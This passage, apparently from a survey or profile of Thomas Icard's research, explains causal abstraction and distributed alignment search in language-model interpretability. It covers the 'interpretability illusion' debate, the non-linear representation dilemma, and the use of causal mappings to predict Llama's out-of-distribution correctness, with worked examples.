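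Alpaca therefore seemed to compare the amount with each bound. The mapping also worked under new conditions. In one check, a mapping found with bounds of $5.49 and $8.49 scored 0.95 with bounds of $2.51 and $5.51. Mappings from the main experiment scored 0.83 when irrelevant text came before the instruction, and 0.83 when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

These checks matter because of the problem with large random networks. On an untrained copy of LLaMA, the search reached scores of up to 0.69, about the same as always giving the most common answer, but those scores fell to zero on these checks.

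The method can only compare causal models that somebody has thought of, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect score would not rule out other correct descriptions. Alpaca and BERT are small and old by the standards of 2026, but researchers still use distributed alignment search and interchange interventions (often called "activation patching") to test ideas about what happens inside newer models.

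### The dispute over "interpretability illusions"

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) raised a more basic objection. They argued that a swap along some direction can change a network's output just as a causal model predicts, even if the network doesn't normally use that direction.

Their simplest example is a network that stores its input x in three hidden units as (x, 0, x). It outputs twice the second unit plus the third, which is x. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second would have one but is always 0, so only the third carries the input to the output. A swap along the direction halfway between the first two units, from a run on 5 into a run on 1, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Replacing the stored input would give the same output, but the third unit hasn't changed.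 The swap took the difference between the inputs from the first unit, which has no effect on the output, and added part of it to the second, which is normally 0.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They gave it sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, which it correctly completes with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model's MLP layers contributed little to this. But distributed alignment search found a direction in one of those layers that seemed to carry the order of the names. Swaps along this direction reduced GPT-2's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, by 46.7% on average, although they changed only 4.2% of its answers. Swapping the whole layer did not reduce the preference. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's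 output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

They got a very different result in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Swaps along a direction there changed 74.8% of the answers, and still changed 63.1% after a similar removal. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the method can work, but that researchers should prefer the residual stream and look for evidence beyond a swap's effect on the output.

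Wu, Geiger, Icard and four others responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They rejected the word "illusion" and described such effects as real facts about how networks represent information. They also argued that the removal test rules out good directions. In the three-unit network, even the critics agree that the third unit carries the input. Removing the part of its direction that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By the reply's calculation, a swap from input 5 into input 1 along this remaining direction gives an output of only 1.8.

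This calculation works only because it leaves the remaining direction at a length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define swaps for directions of length 1. At that length the result is 5, so the third unit passes the test, and so does the supposedly illusory direction. Both pass because the network's single output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, and the removal leaves that direction in both cases. The example therefore can't show whether the test distinguishes good directions from bad ones.

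Both sides accept that this small network can be described in more than one way, since rotating its axes swaps the roles of the two directions. They disagree about what this implies for real models. Makelov and colleagues think the distinction means more in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components. Wu and colleagues see such cases as evidence of structure that a good method should find.

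They also doubted that the GPT-2 result was an example of the problem, because changing 4.2% of answers seemed to them like finding nothing. In their own runs, intervening on the MLP layer changed about 4% of answers, and intervening on the residual stream changed 70%. They pointed out that a large percentage fall in a preference can mean little. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved but the answer is the same. But GPT-2 favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and a 46.7% reduction in the log-odds would bring that down to roughly 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had also argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so three shifts of this size could together change the answer.

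The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, on facts such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues found a direction using one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction found this way only has to make the model repeat the other input's answer, and it may not work for any other fact. Wu and colleagues recommended using many examples to find a direction and different ones to test it.

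The exchange was friendly. All three critics commented on a draft of the reply, which calls their contribution "extremely valuable". Their practical advice has also had some influence. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its results against the same objection partly on the grounds that its swaps take place in the residual stream. Its method also chooses groups of directions that depend on one another as little as possible, rather than those whose swaps have the largest effect.

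## Causal abstraction as a theory of computation, and the move to Goodfire, 2023 to 2026

Distributed alignment search treats a direction that runs across many neurons as a single variable. The existing mathematics of causal abstraction could not represent such variables, because it only let researchers sort whole neurons into separate groups. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) removed this restriction. It began as a preprint by Geiger, Potts and Icard and had eleven authors by the time the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it in 2025. Its two main claims are that its definition of causal abstraction is general and that this definition supplies a common language for the methods researchers already use to study neural networks.

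### The general definition

The definition compares a detailed causal model L, such as a neural network, with a simpler one, H. It uses two translations. One, τ, turns states of L into states of H. The other, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. The simpler model is an abstraction of the detailed one if

τ(result of running L under intervention i) = result of running H under intervention ω(i)

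for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, we can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the simple model, and we get the same answer either way.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The task is again to say whether two pairs both match or both differ, this time with numbers. The simple model has a variable B₁ for whether x₁ equals x₂, a variable B₂ for whether x₃ equals x₄, and an output that compares B₁ with B₂. The network starts with four hidden neurons:

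h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

Let p be h₁ + h₂ and q be h₃ + h₄. The remaining neurons compute

y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)),

and the answer is "yes" if y is 0 and "no" if it is positive.

On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), only the second pair matches. The hidden values are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and the answer is "no". On (0, 0, 0, 0), every hidden value is 0. If we copy h₁ and h₂ from that run into the run on (1, 0, 0, 0), y becomes 0 and the answer changes to "yes". The simple model gives the same answer when we set B₁ to "equal".

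Encoding B₁ takes both neurons. On (0, 1, 0, 0), h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1. If we copy only h₁ from that run into the run on (1, 0, 0, 0), both neurons are 0 and the answer is "yes", although the first pair differs in both inputs. Copying both neurons gives 0.01, which is correct. The 0.99 term doesn't change the answers when the inputs are 0s and 1s, but it can change them for larger numbers. On (3, 0, 1, 0), both pairs differ, but by different amounts, so without the 0.99 term y would be 2 and the answer would be wrong.

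Getting from this network to the simple model takes three steps: ignoring the neurons between the first hidden layer and the output, merging the four hidden neurons into two pairs, and reducing each pair's values to "equal" or "unequal". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that every mapping between groups of neurons and simple variables consists of steps like these.

Trained networks are rarely so tidy, so the general definition also allows interventions that change part of a value and leave the rest as the network computed it. One of the paper's examples works on the digits of a number. Setting the tens digit of 472 to 0 gives 402, whereas an ordinary intervention would overwrite the whole number. Such changes count as interventions on separate variables only if changes to different variables give the same result in either order and a later change to a variable overrides an earlier one.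 Setting digits meets both conditions, but reversing a switch fails the second, because a second reversal restores the original position. The swaps in distributed alignment search also qualify, since they amount to ordinary interventions after a rotation of the axes.

### A common language for interpretability

The paper redescribes many methods, including activation patching, causal mediation analysis, sparse autoencoders and activation steering. Many differ in the simple model they assume. A method that only compares inputs with outputs treats the network as two variables, one of which causes the other. Causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect passes through some part of the network, adds a variable between them. Sparse autoencoders find new variables by describing the network's internal state as a combination of a few active features.

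This makes it easier to see what a result from one method implies for another. It also gives the methods a common measure of partial success, the share of interventions for which the simple model predicts correctly. But researchers must still decide which simple model to try and which mappings to trust, and not everyone has adopted the language. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) rebuilt the theory in category theory, a branch of mathematics about structure and composition, and extended it to quantum circuits. They wrote that the field still had no unified formalism and no consensus on when to use each of several related definitions.

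### What it takes to implement a computation

Philosophers have long asked what makes a physical system, such as a brain or a laptop, carry out one computation rather than another. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam suggested that the system's states must map onto the states of the computation. He and John Searle later argued that such mappings are too easy to find. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a long series of physical states. If we label these as the successive steps of a chess program, the rock would count as running that program.

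David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that the parts of the system must also affect one another as the parts of the computation do. The labels on the rock fail this test, because the rock would have warmed the same way whatever the opponent played. Geiger, Harding and Icard make the requirement precise with causal abstraction. On their account, a system implements a computation if the computation is an abstraction of the system, perhaps after we redescribe the system in new variables. According to the paper, Icard led the writing.

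Allowing new variables is necessary for trained networks, but it also allows some odd redescriptions. Suppose another circuit solves the two-pair task. One component, D₁, records whether the first pair matches, but nothing depends on it. Another, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. No component computes whether the second pair matches. But the second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ have the same value, so we can redescribe the circuit as one that checks each pair and then compares the results.

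The interventions then become strange. To make the circuit behave as if the first pair differed, we have to set D₁ to "unequal" and rewrite the rule for D₂ so that D₂ indicates whether the second pair differs. Many people would say that this circuit does not really use the simple algorithm, but it meets the definition if any redescription is allowed.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem is general. Distributed alignment search uses linear mappings, which can rotate a network's internal space but not bend it. They showed that if mappings can be arbitrarily complicated, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task, provided the network is large enough and each layer preserves all the information about the input and can produce every possible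 output.

Roughly, this works because each input produces a distinct pattern of activations in every layer. A complicated enough mapping can identify the input from that pattern, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and select an internal state that leads to the required output. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

To see whether this happens in practice, they trained mappings of different complexity and measured how often swaps gave the predicted output. They first tested a small network trained on the task with two pairs. With linear mappings, the score for the simple algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored its variables. But with non-linear mappings, the score was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex mapping still scored over 80% on an untrained network with random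 weights.

They then tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences like those about Mary and John, in which the model has to supply the right name. Only the two largest models they tested, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But non-linear mappings matched a simple algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. For the largest model, an eight-layer mapping scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear mappings approached a perfect score only when the model had finished training.

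These experiments go further than the theorem, which applies only to networks that solve the task. They also show that a mapping can be hard to find. One algorithm for the pairs task stores the first object itself, and its score stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their mapping was not powerful enough.

Others see the result as part of a wider problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found apparent responses to the emotions in the photographs. The paper lists causal abstraction among several methods that can find explanations in random networks, and recommends also running every analysis on a randomized copy of the network. Geiger, Icard and their colleagues had already done this in their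 studies of distributed alignment search.

### The answer from generalization

One possible solution is to allow only linear mappings. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this is often sensible, and they knew of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly. But researchers have found such variables in small networks trained to repeat sequences, so always requiring linear mappings could miss real structure.

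Instead, they accept the theorem and keep their broad definition. If a mapping lets us control a network exactly as the algorithm predicts, they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm. But they argue that not every such statement explains much. Besides explaining the behaviour they have already seen, people usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, and a good explanation helps them predict this.

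Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. If the child really checks each pair and compares the results, they should also succeed with arrows pointing up or down. If the child fails, the original test did not show what we thought. Similarly, a mapping that works only on the inputs used to find it is little evidence of how a network works. For example, Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear mapping on one set of names, and it failed when they tested it on another.

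The two sides agree more than their titles suggest, since both conclude that causal abstraction is not enough by itself and both point to generalization as a way to tell good mappings from bad ones. The drawback of the philosophers' answer is that "this network implements that algorithm" becomes a weak statement, and the interesting question is whether the mapping helps predict anything new. The philosophers offer no general rule for deciding this in advance, and they expect the right restrictions on mappings to differ between brains and neural networks and from task to task.

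### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao, Icard and two colleagues tested whether causal mappings help with prediction. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, five kinds of task and tried to predict which of its answers were correct.

One task, also used in the Alpaca study, was to say whether a price lay between two bounds. The researchers already had a causal model of this task and had used distributed alignment search to find where Llama stored the causal model's variables. To judge Llama's answer to a new question, they used a method they called counterfactual simulation. They copied the state of a variable from the run on that question into runs on familiar questions that Llama had answered correctly. If the outputs changed as the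 causal model predicted, the new answer was probably correct too.

They compared it with Llama's confidence, meaning the probability it gave its answer, and with a probe trained to recognize correct answers from Llama's internal state at the end of the question. Then they changed details that should not matter, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. The scores below are the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For confidence and simulation, the scores are the best among the versions tested.

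| Task | Confidence | Probe | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, familiar format | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Prices, new currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Mary and John sentences, familiar names | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Mary and John sentences, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| General knowledge exam, familiar format | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| General knowledge exam, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

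The difference is clearest in the price task. The probe was the best of the three methods on familiar questions, but it lost most of its advantage over guessing when the questions used a new currency symbol, while simulation lost much less. Simulation was the best method in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

The advantage was small on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. Its questions range from abstract algebra to international law and share little except their multiple-choice format, so the researchers had only a very incomplete causal model of how Llama answers them. Simulation therefore works best where researchers already understand the task well. It also requires many extra runs of the model. A method that only read the value of a variable took less computation but usually did worse.

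Huang and colleagues also found that mappings with better swap scores generally predicted correctness better. Some states in early layers, however, had strong effects on the output but predicted correctness poorly, probably because Llama computes them equally well whether or not it then answers correctly. This fits the view that a state can control a model's behaviour without predicting it. Huang and colleagues tested only linear mappings, so their results show that these can predict behaviour on new inputs, but not whether non-linear ones could do as well.

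### Changes from further training

Explaining how further training changes a model is a related problem. Many reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, start as ordinary language models. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which Icard co-wrote, compares two reasoning models, each with the model it started from. The method keeps the original model's MLP layers and trains a small add-on for each to reproduce what the extra training changed. Each add-on consists of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

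In the smaller, seven-billion-parameter pair, only about 9% of the features seemed directly related to reasoning behaviour. The researchers traced hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 features, or 2.5% of the total. Removing these features from the add-ons cut answer length by more than half and did not reduce accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Much of this hesitation seems to rely on computation the original model could already do.

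### Teaching, Goodfire and public statements

By 2026 interpretability had become a large part of Icard's work. Besides teaching the Stanford course that spring, he is spending his year at Goodfire working full-time on the science of interpretability. Goodfire announced its Series B funding round in February 2026. According to Goodfire's *Stanford Guest Lectures*, the company's research ranges from how models memorize to how to make the later stages of their training interpretable.

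Icard himself has said little in public about AI safety, risk or governance, and the closest statements come from joint papers. Huang and colleagues, for example, suggest that understanding a model's internal causes could help make it safer and more reliable. That is a reason to do the research, but it doesn't show Icard's view of how dangerous advanced AI is or what companies and governments should do about it.
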